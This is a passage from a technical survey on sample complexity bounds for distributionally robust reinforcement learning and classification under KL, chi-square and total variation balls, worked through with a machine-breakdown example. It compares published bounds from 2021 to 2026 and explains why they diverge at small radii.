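So far the decision maker has acted once. In many problems each action also changes the situation the next one faces, as when a robot takes a step or a shop decides how much stock to carry into next week. The decision maker then uses a KL ball at every step, small errors at each step add up, and the number of samples needed depends on how far ahead the decision maker looks. Most research on how error bounds behave as the radius goes to zero concerns this setting, known as robust reinforcement learning.

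### A ball around every transition

A Markov decision process models decisions taken in sequence. In each period the decision maker observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ drawn from a distribution P(·|s, a). A policy assigns an action to every state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives a reward received t periods from now a weight of γ^t. The value of a policy is its expected total of discounted rewards, which cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

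Suppose a machine earns 1 a month at full speed but breaks down for good with probability 0.05 each month. At low speed it earns 0.165 a month and never breaks down. With γ = 0.99, full speed has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95) = 16.81 and low speed a value of 0.165/0.01 = 16.50. A decision maker who trusts the model runs the machine at full speed.

The robust version puts a KL ball of radius ρ around each transition distribution P(·|s, a). An adversary picks one distribution from each ball, and its choice for one state–action pair does not restrict its choice for another, a property called (s, a)-rectangularity. At radius 0.0001 the adversary can raise the monthly probability of a breakdown only from 0.05 to 0.0531. But the increase applies every month, so the value of full speed falls to 15.98 and low speed becomes the robust choice.

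A radius this small can matter over a long sequence of decisions because the divergence adds up. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole histories is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. In the worst case the machine lasts 18.8 months on average, so a radius of 0.0001 each month allows a total divergence of about 0.0019 over its life.

Rectangularity makes the adversary stronger than it may be in reality, where one underlying cause often shifts many transition probabilities together. Its advantage is computational, because Yang and colleagues point out that solving a robust Markov decision process without some such structure can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They also study a weaker version, s-rectangularity, where the actions available in a state share one divergence budget. The best policy may then choose at random between actions, because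 the adversary cannot do the most damage to all of them at once. With a separate ball for every state-action pair, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

### The robust Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the highest value that any policy can guarantee from state s. Because the adversary can treat every pair separately, V satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over Q with KL(Q‖P(·|s, a)) ≤ ρ of E_Q[V(s′)] }.

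The inner minimum is the one-step problem from earlier sections with V(s′) as the reward, so the dual formula reduces it to a one-dimensional search over λ for each state-action pair.

Robust value iteration starts from V = 0 and applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation repeatedly. If two candidate value functions differ by at most d in every state, their expectations differ by at most d under any Q, so their worst-case expectations also differ by at most d. Each pass therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 passes reduce an initial error of 100 to 1. The resulting policy's loss can be larger than this error, up to 2γ^T/(1−γ)² after T passes, so guaranteeing a loss below 1 takes about 990 passes.

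In practice P is unknown. The standard theoretical setting assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state–action pair on request. The learner draws n next states for each pair, uses their frequencies as P̂, and runs robust value iteration with balls around P̂. Panaganti and Kalathil (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, called this method robust empirical value iteration. With D pairs, it uses nD samples in total. The accuracy ε is the largest gap, over all starting states, between the best possible robust value and the learned policy's robust value. It is the robust excess cost measured in rewards.

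Panaganti and Kalathil also construct a process with two possible models in which the policy that ignores the adversary, and is optimal for the nominal model, falls short of the robust optimal policy by an amount proportional to 1/(1−γ). Up to a constant factor, this is the largest shortfall any policy can have.

### How one-step errors accumulate

Take a fixed policy, and let V and V̂ be its robust values with the balls around P and P̂. Let G be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state, and let e be the largest error in the one-step worst-case expectation of V when P̂ replaces P. The gap in one period has two sources. The values of the next states are wrong, which contributes at most γG, and the worst-case expectation is wrong, which contributes at most γe. So G ≤ γG + γe, and

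G ≤ γe/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, a one-step error can grow by a factor of 99. For the machine the factor is only about 16, because errors stop accumulating once it breaks down. For example, if we overstate the worst-case probability of a breakdown by 0.001, the one-step error is about 0.016 and the error in the value is about 0.25.

Since V can range from 0 to 1/(1−γ), the one-step error is of order 1/((1−γ)√n) and G is of order 1/((1−γ)²√n). An accuracy of ε then needs a number of samples proportional to 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²). Ordinary reinforcement learning does better. Its best possible sample complexity, up to logarithms, is

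D/((1−γ)³ε²),

which this section calls the ordinary rate.

The saving comes from a tighter bound on the variance. The error in estimating E[V(s′)] depends on the variance of V(s′), which cannot be at its maximum in every period. The total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so its variance is at most 1/(4(1−γ)²), and the one-step variances, suitably discounted, add up to that variance. Wang, Bastian and colleagues use this to show that the discounted sum of the one-step standard deviations is at most √(1+γ)/(2γ(1−γ)^(3/2)). At γ = 0.99 this bound is about 710, compared with 5,000 if the standard deviation is assumed to be at its maximum of 50 in every period.

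The saving does not carry over automatically to robust problems. The variance budget applies only under the worst-case model, along which the errors accumulate, but the samples come from P. In the centred-weight argument for a single decision, one part of the error depended on the spread of the cost under P around its worst-case mean. By Pinsker's inequality, the corresponding spread of V can exceed its worst-case variance by about √ρ times the square of its range. Taking the square root gives an extra standard deviation of order ρ^(1/4)/(1−γ) in each period, which the variance budget does not limit. Over 1/(1−γ) periods, the extra error adds up to order ρ^(1/4)/(1−γ)², and squaring it gives a sample complexity √ρ/(1−γ) times the ordinary rate. This extra term vanishes as the ball shrinks, but it can be large when γ is close to one.

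Another difficulty is that V̂ depends on the same samples as P̂, while the usual inequalities require a function chosen in advance. Panaganti and Kalathil make their error bound hold for every possible value function at once, which multiplies the sample complexity by S, the number of states. Wang, Bastian and colleagues avoid this factor with an auxiliary problem for each state, in which the decision maker who reaches that state stays there forever and receives a fixed total value θ. This problem's value function does not use the samples from that state, so the usual inequalities apply. When θ equals the estimated value of the state, the auxiliary problem has the same value function as the original. The proof therefore needs only a fine grid of values for the single number θ, instead of a cover of all functions on S states.

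### Bounds from 2021 to 2025

Early bounds for KL balls were very large. One by Zhou and colleagues (2021) grew like 1/ρ² and, as both Yang and colleagues and Panaganti and Kalathil point out, hid an exponential dependence on 1/(1−γ) in an unspecified constant. Panaganti and Kalathil made it explicit. Apart from logarithms, their bound is

S·D·exp(1/(1−γ))/(ρ²(1−γ)⁴ε²),

and the exponent in the full theorem also contains an unspecified constant that depends on the problem. A factor like this appears when a proof replaces the average of exp(−V/λ) by its smallest possible value, exp(−1/(λ(1−γ))). Yang and colleagues, who worked on the problem at the same time, replaced the exponential with 1/p_min². Here p_min is the smallest positive transition probability over all pairs. They kept the factor of 1/ρ².

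*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) studies learning from data that an existing policy has already produced, which may cover some state-action pairs poorly. The method subtracts a penalty from a pair's estimated robust value when the pair has few records, so the learned policy avoids actions that look good only by chance. The number of samples needed depends on how well the data cover the pairs that the best robust policy would visit. When the data cover everything evenly, the bound is D/(p_min·ρ²(1−γ)⁴ε²), which is linear in the number of states and in 1/p_min. Here p_min covers only transitions that the best robust policy can encounter, so it can be larger than the p_min in other papers.

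Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023) studied problems with a fixed number of steps. Wang, Bastian and colleagues list that paper's bound with the factor 1/ρ² and the exponential, but without the extra factor of S.

The work on variance-reduced Q-learning by Wang, Si and colleagues, described in the previous section, removed the radius from the bounds in 2023, but only for small balls. Q-learning is model-free, meaning it updates value estimates directly from samples and never stores P̂. This saves memory but is awkward with KL balls, because the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the expectation. Earlier model-free methods removed the bias by drawing a random level k and then 2^(k+1) samples, but high levels were common enough that the expected number of samples was infinite. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Wang,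 Zou and Wang, 2024) caps the level, which introduces a small bias that shrinks exponentially as the cap rises. Its bound is D/(p_min²(1−γ)⁵ε²) and holds for balls of any size.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) proves a bound of D/(p_min(1−γ)⁴ε²) for every positive radius when the actions in a state share a budget. Yang and colleagues' bound for that setting has an extra factor equal to the number of actions. The 2025 bound requires at least (12/p_min)·log(4SD/β) samples for each pair, where β is the allowed probability of failure. For the machine, this is about 1,550 samples at 95% confidence.

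The table compares these bounds and the 2026 bound with the ordinary rate. The last column shows each bound as a multiple of that rate, ignoring constants and logarithms, for the machine at full speed (γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.05 and ρ = 0.0001).

| Bound | Dependence on ρ | Dependence on p_min | Dependence on γ | Multiple of the ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panaganti and Kalathil | 1/ρ² | not explicit | exp(1/(1−γ))/(1−γ)⁴ | over 10⁵⁰ |
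| Yang and colleagues | 1/ρ² | 1/p_min² | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | 4 × 10¹² · S |
| Shi and Chi | 1/ρ² | 1/p_min | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Xu and colleagues | 1/ρ² | not explicit | exp(1/(1−γ))/(1−γ)⁴ | over 10⁵⁰ |
| Wang, Si and colleagues | none, if ρ < p_min/24 | 1/p_min³ | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | 800,000 |
| Wang, Zou and Wang | none | 1/p_min² | 1/(1−γ)⁵ | 4,000,000 |
| Li, Wang and Si | none | 1/p_min | 1/(1−γ)⁴ | 2,000 |
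| Wang, Bastian and colleagues | finite, and falls with ρ | none for ρ ≤ p_min | 1/(1−γ)³ for ρ ≤ (1−γ)² | 2 |

Summaries of the first three rows in later papers are unreliable. The comparison by Wang, Bastian and colleagues omits ρ from the bounds of Panaganti and Kalathil and of Yang and colleagues, and it gives Shi and Chi's bound with a single factor of 1/ρ. With that factor, the multiple would be 2 × 10⁷ instead of 2 × 10¹¹. The error does not matter when the radius is near one, but it makes the bound look much smaller than it is at small radii.

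### The 2026 upper bounds

In November 2026 Wang, Bastian and colleagues proved that for radii up to one, the number of samples needed is, up to constants and logarithms, the ordinary rate multiplied by

min{ exp(2ρ/p_min), 1 + 2√ρ/p_min, 2/p_min } + √ρ/(1−γ).

The minimum limits how much the worst-case distribution can increase the probability of a rare transition, and its three entries correspond to the three limits on the largest weight in the previous section. The last term is the mismatch between the variances under P and under the worst-case model.

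When ρ is below both p_min and (1−γ)², the minimum is at most e² and the last term is at most one, so the sample complexity is of the same order as in ordinary learning. Wang, Bastian and colleagues describe this as the first result to recover the ordinary rate. The condition on γ is strict, since the radius must be below 0.0001 at γ = 0.99 and below 0.000001 at γ = 0.999. The machine is right at the edge of this condition, where the minimum is 1.004 and the last term is 1, which add up to about 2.

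For radii between one and log(1/p_min), the multiple of the ordinary rate is

1/p_min + e^ρ/(1−γ).

The next table shows how the bounds change with the radius for the same γ and p_min. The last column gives the best known lower bound on the number of samples any method needs in the worst case.

| Radius | Shi and Chi | Li, Wang and Si | Wang, Bastian and colleagues | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
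| 0.0001 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2,000 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁹ | 2,000 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁷ | 2,000 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 45 | 11 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 290 | 270 |

Shi and Chi's bound falls as the radius grows, but the new bound rises, so the older bound gave the wrong trend at small radii.

The table compares only rates, and the actual guarantee is far weaker than the table suggests. For the machine, with two states and two speeds, the theorem at 95% confidence applies only from about 48 billion samples per state-speed pair, where it limits the loss in robust value to about 57 when the largest possible value is 100. A direct calculation shows that, at radius 0.0001, an error of one standard deviation in the breakdown frequency observed over n records changes the robust value of full speed by about 57/√n, so a standard error of 1 takes only about 3,200 records. The same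 accuracy for the ordinary value takes about 3,700.

The machine's worst-case value also takes fewer records to estimate as the ball grows. At radius 0.01 the value is 10.8, and a standard error of 1 requires only about 1,000 records, because the machine breaks down sooner and errors have less time to accumulate. The rising multiples in the table are for the hardest process at each radius, and a particular process can behave quite differently.

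### Lower bounds and the gaps that remain

For radii below 1−γ, the only lower bound is the ordinary rate, which Shi and Chi proved to be necessary for robust learning too. From 1−γ up to log(1/p_min), Wang, Bastian and colleagues prove that some processes require at least the ordinary rate multiplied by

max{ 1, ρe^ρ/(1−γ), ρ²(1−γ)/p_min }.

One proves a bound like this by constructing two processes that produce almost the same samples but need different policies. Any learning method with too few samples then fails on at least one of them with probability above one eighth. The second entry in the maximum means that at a constant radius, the sample complexity must grow like 1/(1−γ)⁴, so robust learning with a KL ball is harder than ordinary learning when the decision maker looks far ahead. The third entry means that the difficulty caused by rare transitions at such radii is real and not just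 a weakness of the proofs.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds depends on p_min. If p_min is at least 1−γ, as it is for the machine, the bounds agree up to logarithmic factors when ρ is at most (1−γ)² or above one. In between, they differ by at most a factor of 1/√(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99. The difference is largest near ρ = 1−γ, in the third row of the table.

The gap between the bounds is much larger when transitions are rarer. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.01 and a p_min of one in a million, the upper bound is on the order of 100,000 times the ordinary rate, while the lower bound equals the ordinary rate. According to the paper's introduction, the gap never exceeds the larger of 1/(1−γ) and (1−γ)/p_min, which would be 10,000 here, but the detailed comparison later in the paper allows a gap on the order of 100,000.

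Much of this gap probably comes from the upper bound. Its proof uses Pinsker's inequality to limit how much the worst distribution can multiply the probability of a rare transition. In this example the limit is about 71,000, while the true factor, from the equation for rare losses in the previous section, is about 1,600. A sharper estimate might therefore lower the upper bound considerably, although the variance comparison later in the proof would still need checking. The lower bound could also rise, since it does not use the adversary for radii below 1−γ.

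### When the adversary can choose any possible transition

Once ρ reaches log(1/p_min), every ball contains the distribution that moves to the worst possible next state with certainty. This is the saturation of the single-decision problem, now at every pair. The robust Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ with P(s′|s, a) > 0 of V(s′) }.

Researchers call this the worst-path problem because the decision maker plans for the worst path the process can follow. As in the single-decision problem, the learner only needs to find out which transitions are possible. Wang, Bastian and colleagues show that the best possible sample complexity is then D/p_min, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of ε and γ.

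For the machine, the threshold is log 20, or about 3.0. At or above this radius, the worst case at full speed is a breakdown in the first month, and the value is 1. With 59 records at full speed, the chance of seeing no breakdown is below 5%, and a single breakdown in the data is enough to compute the robust value exactly. Just below the threshold, the robust value still depends on the exact probability, so the number of samples needed grows like 1/ε². Shi and Chi's lower bound for large balls also grows like 1/ε², but it is consistent with this result because it covers radii between log(1/p_min) − 6 and log(1/p_min) − 5, where the ball is not yet saturated.

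A decision maker is unlikely to want the worst-path policy, because it treats a one-in-a-million accident as certain and gives it the same weight as a common one. But the threshold radius for this policy falls as p_min rises. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.2, a radius of 1.61 is enough to produce it.

### What the experiments test

Wang, Bastian and colleagues report no simulations and list them as further work. Earlier papers include experiments, but these do not establish how the error depends on the KL radius when the radius is small.

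Panaganti and Kalathil tested robust empirical value iteration on two standard problems, using balls based on total variation and chi-squared divergence instead of KL. In the first, a gambler bets on coin flips until the balance reaches 100 dollars or runs out. They trained the policies on a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, then tested them at lower probabilities. As the probability fell, the ordinary policy won far less often, while the robust policy's win rate dropped less. With 3,000 samples, the learned robust policy was close to the one computed from the true model.

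The second problem, FrozenLake, is an eight-by-eight grid in which a walker on slippery ice must reach a goal without falling into the water. The walker moved in the intended direction with probability 0.4 in training but only 0.2 in the tests, where a random action also sometimes replaced the chosen one. The robust policy reached the goal more often than the ordinary one. Panaganti and Kalathil also tried total variation radii from 0.1 to 1.6 and found that 1.2 was most often the best across the tests. Total variation never exceeds one by the paper's definition, so these radii are presumably on a scale twice as large. The search used the test conditions, which a decision maker would not usually know in advance.

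Yang and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the estimated robust value is approximately normally distributed around the true one, with an error of order 1/√n, which makes it possible to compute confidence intervals. In their simulations with large samples, these intervals contained the true value about as often as the theory predicts. An experiment that held the process fixed and lowered the KL radius towards zero would test the newer bounds directly and with little computation.

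### Several decision makers

In a Markov game, several agents act at once and their joint action determines the next state. In the robust version, each agent has its own radius and adversary, so different agents may plan for different worst cases of the same game. A policy for the group is a robust equilibrium if no agent can raise its own worst-case value by changing only its own behaviour.

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, September 2026) studies agents that learn by playing instead of querying a simulator. The agents see only the nominal transitions but want to do well under the worst ones. Their data would never include an outcome that is impossible in the nominal game, but KL balls automatically exclude such outcomes.

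The method fits one function that returns the dual variables λ for any state and joint action, instead of solving the dual formula separately for each. For each joint policy, it estimates every agent's robust value, then subtracts a penalty when the estimate fits the robust Bellman equation poorly on the data so far. The agents play an equilibrium of the resulting game for one episode, add the new data, and repeat. The total shortfall from equilibrium over K episodes grows like √K, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero, apart from any error from the fitted function.

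Ghosh and colleagues compare their KL bound with an earlier one for agents that learn online. The earlier bound contains 1/ρ², 1/p_min and exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps in an episode. With ten steps, the exponential is about 10⁸⁷. The new bound does not contain p_min, and it depends on the radius ρ only through max{1, ρ⁴}, which equals 1 when ρ ≤ 1.

The apparent match with single-agent progress depends on the assumption that the dual variables stay in a bounded set on which the dual loss is also bounded. However, the optimal λ goes to infinity as the ball shrinks. If the set is fixed and its largest λ is λ_max, the best λ in it at a tiny radius leaves an error of about s²/(2λ_max) in each one-step worst case, where s is the standard deviation of the next state's value. The bound includes this as a separate approximation error. The set can instead grow as the radius falls, but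 then the bound is independent of ρ only if the loss stays bounded on the larger set.

The method is also impractical as written because it evaluates every deterministic joint policy in every episode. Two agents with two actions each and ten states have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint policies for a single step. Ghosh and colleagues also assume that a separate routine finds the equilibrium, since they study how much data the method needs, not how much computation. In their experiment, which used total variation balls, the robust agents performed much better under changed transitions than agents trained by a non-robust version of the method. They performed about as well as agents trained by a robust method that stores a separate value for every state and joint action.

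## Rare outcomes and other ways of measuring distance

With a KL ball, a very rare, high-loss outcome can make learning extremely slow, because the ball may include distributions that give that outcome far more weight than the data can justify or rule out. Other distance measures restrict the adversary differently, so some of the findings so far apply only to KL.

### How far a ball can raise one probability

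Suppose an event has probability p under the nominal model P. In *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss ask how high an adversary can push that probability, a problem they call event inflation. The answer is the largest q whose two-outcome divergence from p is at most ρ. To see why, consider any Q in the ball, with ratio L = Q/P. Replacing L with its average under P, separately inside and outside the event, keeps the event's probability under Q and, by Jensen's inequality, does not raise the divergence. The adversary can therefore do just as well by multiplying the probability of every outcome in the event by one factor and that of every other outcome by another. The argument works for any divergence of the form E_P[f(L)] with f convex, including KL.

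For KL this is the equation that gave option B's robust cost:

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ.

Hold ρ fixed and let p go to zero. Then q must go to zero as well, since otherwise the first term would grow without limit. What survives in the limit is q log(1/p) = ρ, so

q ≈ ρ/log(1/p).

The approximation sets in slowly. At p = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.01 it gives 0.0007, while the exact value is 0.0016.

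Aigner-Horev and colleagues compare KL with the Cressie–Read family of divergences, which use

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1))

for an order k above 1. KL is the limit as k falls to 1, and k = 2 gives half the chi-square divergence E_P[(L − 1)²]. At k = 2 the two-outcome divergence is (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so the worst case has a closed form,

q = p + √(2ρp(1 − p)),

until q reaches 1 at p = 1/(1 + 2ρ). For other orders and a rare event, q is approximately (k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · p^(1−1/k).

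The difference comes from how much of the radius the adversary uses to raise a rare event's probability from p to a much larger q. Under KL it uses roughly q·log(q/p), which grows only with the logarithm of q/p. Under order k it uses roughly q·(q/p)^(k−1)/(k(k − 1)), which grows with a power of q/p. The table gives the worst-case probability at radius 0.01.

| Nominal probability | KL | Order 1.5 | Chi-square (order 2) | Order 4 |
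|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.138 |
| 0.01 | 0.0270 | 0.0254 | 0.0241 | 0.0203 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0038 | 0.0023 | 0.0015 | 0.00059 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016 | 0.00040 | 0.00014 | 0.000019 |

For option B, in the first row, the choice of divergence hardly matters. But for a one-in-a-million event, the adversary can multiply the probability by about 1,570 in the KL ball, 142 in the chi-square ball and 19 in the ball of order 4. The radius at which the adversary can make that event certain differs even more: it is 13.8 under KL and about 500,000 under chi-square.

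### Matching radii across papers

The entries in the first row of the table agree because f_k has second derivative 1 at t = 1 for every k, and only this number matters for small reweightings. In the small-ball expansion of the robust cost, the first term that depends on ρ is therefore s√(2ρ) for every k. For other smooth f, the coefficient of s√ρ is √(2/f″(1)).

Many papers define the chi-square divergence without the factor of one half. For small reweightings, KL is about half of this version, so a chi-square radius of σ corresponds to a KL radius of about ρ = σ/2. A chi-square radius of 0.02 in one paper is therefore comparable to a KL radius of about 0.01 in another.

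The match between KL and chi-square balls fails for larger reweightings. Jensen's inequality gives KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1 + E_P[(L − 1)²]), where L = dQ/dP, so every distribution in the chi-square ball ½E_P[(L − 1)²] ≤ ρ also lies in the KL ball of radius log(1 + 2ρ). The reverse inclusion fails because a KL ball can contain distributions whose chi-square divergence is very large.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and no single conversion matches its radius to a KL radius. A total variation ball of radius σ can add σ to the probability of any event, whatever its nominal probability. To agree with a KL ball of radius 0.01 to first order, σ would have to be 0.042 for option B and 0.0045 for an event with probability 0.001. According to *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a small Wasserstein ball penalises how steeply the cost changes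 with the outcome, and the penalty does not depend on the standard deviation.

### Learning a classifier

Aigner-Horev and colleagues apply event inflation to classification. A classifier h assigns one of two labels to each case and has a cost of 1 when it is wrong, so its expected cost is its error rate and its robust cost is the worst-case probability q of an error. As with Hu and Hong's succeed-or-fail decisions, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the data also has the lowest estimated robust cost, so a learner can choose a classifier without considering the ball.

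The ball still changes how much data the learner needs, because a small error in estimating the error rate may become a large error in q. The guarantee must hold for every distribution P, as in standard probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The amount of data needed also depends on the size of the set of classifiers, measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the set can label in every possible way.

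In the realisable case, some classifier in the set never errs. The learner picks one that makes no mistakes on the data, and the goal is a worst-case error of at most ε. This is equivalent to an ordinary error rate of at most the value that the ball inflates to ε. For ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the table gives this maximum ordinary error rate for each ball, and the number of mistake-free records needed to establish it with 95% confidence for one classifier fixed in advance.

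| Ball | Required error rate | Mistake-free records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 299 |
| Order 4 | 0.0020 | 1,490 |
| Chi-square (order 2) | 0.00046 | 6,600 |
| Order 1.5 | 0.00012 | 24,200 |
| Order 1.1 | 0.0000038 | 790,000 |
| KL | 0.00000017 | 17.8 million |

For the whole set of classifiers, Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that the number of records needed in the realisable case is, up to a constant that depends on k,

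max{ 1/ε, ρ^(1/(k−1))/ε^(k/(k−1)) } · (d + log(1/β)),

where β is the allowed probability of failure. The upper and lower bounds match. For chi-square the robust entry is ρ/ε², and for order 1.5 it is ρ²/ε³. As ρ goes to zero the entry 1/ε takes over, which is the rate for ordinary classification, and this already happens once ρ is small compared with ε.

If every classifier in the set makes some errors, which is called the agnostic case, ordinary learning needs about 1/ε² records instead of 1/ε. The robust version needs

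max{ 1/ε², ρ^(1/(k−1))/ε^max(2, k/(k−1)) } · (d + log(1/β)),

up to logarithms. For orders of 2 and above, the dependence on ε stays at 1/ε² and only the factor in front grows with the radius. For orders below 2 the power of 1/ε rises, to 3 at order 1.5. At order 1.5 and ε = 0.01, the extra entry overtakes the ordinary one at a radius of about 0.1.

Order 2 is the dividing line because the rate depends on which of two kinds of classifier is harder to assess, and this changes at order 2. The slope of q as a function of p is of order 1 + (ρ/p)^(1/k), so a given estimation error matters most when p is small, but the estimation error is also smaller there. For a classifier with an error rate well away from zero, the estimation error is of order √(d/n) and the slope is moderate. For one with an error rate around d/n, the estimation error is only of order d/n, but the ball increases it to about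 ρ^(1/k)(d/n)^(1−1/k). Below order 2, this quantity shrinks more slowly than √(d/n) and so determines the rate.

These results close a gap left by Zhou and Liu, who in 2023 gave the first bounds of this kind for chi-square balls. Aigner-Horev and colleagues report their upper bounds as of order d/ε² in the realisable case and d/ε⁴ in the agnostic case, and their lower bounds as d/ε and d/ε². The correct order is d/ε² in both cases, which matches the earlier upper bound in the realisable case and the earlier lower bound in the agnostic case. The loose agnostic upper bound comes from replacing the formula for q with the cruder (1 + √(2ρ))√p, which treats every estimation error as if it occurred near p = 0.

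Duchi and Namkoong had already found the same powers of n for general bounded costs, with lower bounds built on a cost that is usually 0 and rarely M. The power arises because, as with KL, a loss with probability 1/n is often missing from n records. The estimated robust cost is then zero, while the true one is about (k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · n^(−(1−1/k)). At order k = 2 this shrinks like 1/√n, as fast as ordinary sampling error, and at lower orders it shrinks more slowly. For a million records at radius 0.01, the mistake is 0.0016 for KL and 0.00014 for chi-square (last row of the first table). The standard error of an ordinary error rate at that sample size is at most 0.0005.

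### Bounds that diverge at small radii

Outside KL, too, many bounds grow without limit as the radius goes to zero. Duchi and Namkoong's bound on the gap between estimated and true robust cost contains the factor c_k/(c_k − 1), where

c_k = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k).

For chi-square at radius 0.001 this factor is about 1,000, and it tends to infinity as ρ goes to zero.

The cause is again a dual variable. For orders above 1, the robust cost is the minimum over a number η of

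c_k · E_P[max(c − η, 0)^(k/(k−1))]^((k−1)/k) + η.

Take k = 2 and a ball small enough that the best η lies below every possible cost. The expectation is then s² + (m − η)², with m and s the mean and standard deviation of the cost, and setting the derivative to zero gives

m − η = s/√(2ρ).

Substituting this back gives a robust cost of exactly m + s√(2ρ). As the ball shrinks, η goes to minus infinity at the same rate as the optimal λ of a KL ball goes to infinity. For option B at radius 0.001, η is −6.6.

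Duchi and Namkoong's proof controls the estimation error for all η in an interval that is certain to contain the best one, and whose length is of order 1/(c_k − 1), or about 1/((k − 1)ρ). As in the KL proofs, the interval grows like 1/ρ although the best η moves only like 1/√ρ, and the proof does not use the near cancellation between the two large terms in the formula. According to Aigner-Horev and colleagues, Zhou and Liu's agnostic chi-square bound and their more general 2026 bound also diverge. Working with q directly avoids the dual variable, but only for costs that take two values.

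The same thing happens in multi-stage problems. For chi-square balls, *Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (2023) has a bound with the factor ((1 + 2ρ)/(√(1 + 2ρ) − 1))⁴, which is about 10¹² at a radius of ρ = 0.001.

### Why KL is the excluded case

Every result of Aigner-Horev and colleagues assumes k > 1, and the constants may grow without bound as k falls to 1. The exponent k/(k − 1) does grow without bound, from 2 at k = 2 to 3 at k = 1.5 and 11 at k = 1.1. They leave the KL rate open.

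For the realisable case, the reduction to one number already gives an answer.

 

The robust error is at most ε exactly when the ordinary error rate is at most the p that the ball inflates to ε. For KL and small ε, that p is close to ε·exp(−ρ/ε − 1). Ordinary realisable learning to an error rate of p takes of order (d + log(1/β))/p records, and no method can do better. The robust version therefore needs of order

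(1/ε) · exp(ρ/ε) · (d + log(1/β))

records, which grows faster than any power of 1/ε. In the example with ρ = 0.1, tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the number of mistake-free records from 17.8 million to about 790 billion. Under chi-square it rises from 6,600 to about 25,000.

The agnostic case is at least as hard, since an agnostic learner must also succeed when a perfect classifier exists. An upper bound follows from Duchi and Namkoong's observation that q is a concave function of p, which means that misestimating the error rate by Δ changes q by at most the inflated value of Δ. By standard learning theory, Δ is of order √(d/n) for all classifiers at once, so a number of records of order exp(4ρ/ε), times powers of 1/ε, is enough. The exponent is therefore between ρ/ε and 4ρ/ε. In both cases, the growth begins only when ε is small compared with ρ.

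### Sequential decisions with other balls

In multi-stage problems the shape of the ball can decide whether robustness makes learning harder or easier. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, study total variation and chi-square balls around every transition, using the simulator setting and robust value iteration described in the previous section. For total variation with radius σ, they prove matching upper and lower bounds of

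D/((1 − γ)² · max{1 − γ, σ} · ε²),

up to logarithms, where D is the number of state–action pairs. This equals the ordinary rate while σ is below 1 − γ and falls as the ball grows. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, robust learning needs about a tenth of the samples.

The reason is that a total variation adversary makes the states more alike. From any state, it can move a probability of σ to the worst state. The best state's value is therefore at most 1 + γ[(1 − σ)·(best value) + σ·(worst value)], while the worst state's value is at least γ times itself. Subtracting gives

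best value − worst value ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)),

which is 9.2 at σ = 0.1, compared with 100 at σ = 0. A smaller spread in value means that an error in a transition probability does less damage. For the machine of the previous section, a radius of 0.1 raises the monthly breakdown probability from 0.05 to 0.15. About 74 records then estimate the value of full speed with a standard error of 1, against 3,700 without a ball.

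Learning is easy in this setting because the total variation ball, unlike a KL ball, allows moves to states that are impossible under the nominal model. The learner therefore knows in advance which state the adversary will favour. If the adversary were limited to transitions that are possible under the nominal model, missing a single one could cause an error proportional to σ, however rare that transition was.

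For chi-square balls, defined without the factor of one half, Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound of D(1 + σ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). When the radius σ is around one, their lower bound is of the same order, so robust learning is harder than ordinary learning by a factor of order 1/(1 − γ). For very large balls, the lower bound is proportional to σ. In between, it dips below the ordinary rate, but this is not evidence that the problem becomes easy there, because the upper bound does not dip.

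The two dual formulas explain much of the contrast. Let V_α be the value of the next state capped at α. The worst-case expected value is

- for total variation, the maximum over α of E_P[V_α] − σ(α − min V);
- for chi-square, the maximum over α of E_P[V_α] − √(σ·Var_P(V_α)).

The total variation penalty does not involve P, so the learner has to estimate only a mean. With the chi-square penalty, the learner must also estimate a standard deviation. When a bad transition is rare, the variance is close to zero, where the square root is steepest, so a small error in the transition probability causes a much larger error in the penalty. Total variation is the harshest of these measures towards rare events, but it is also the easiest to learn under, because its worst case changes one for one with the estimated probability.

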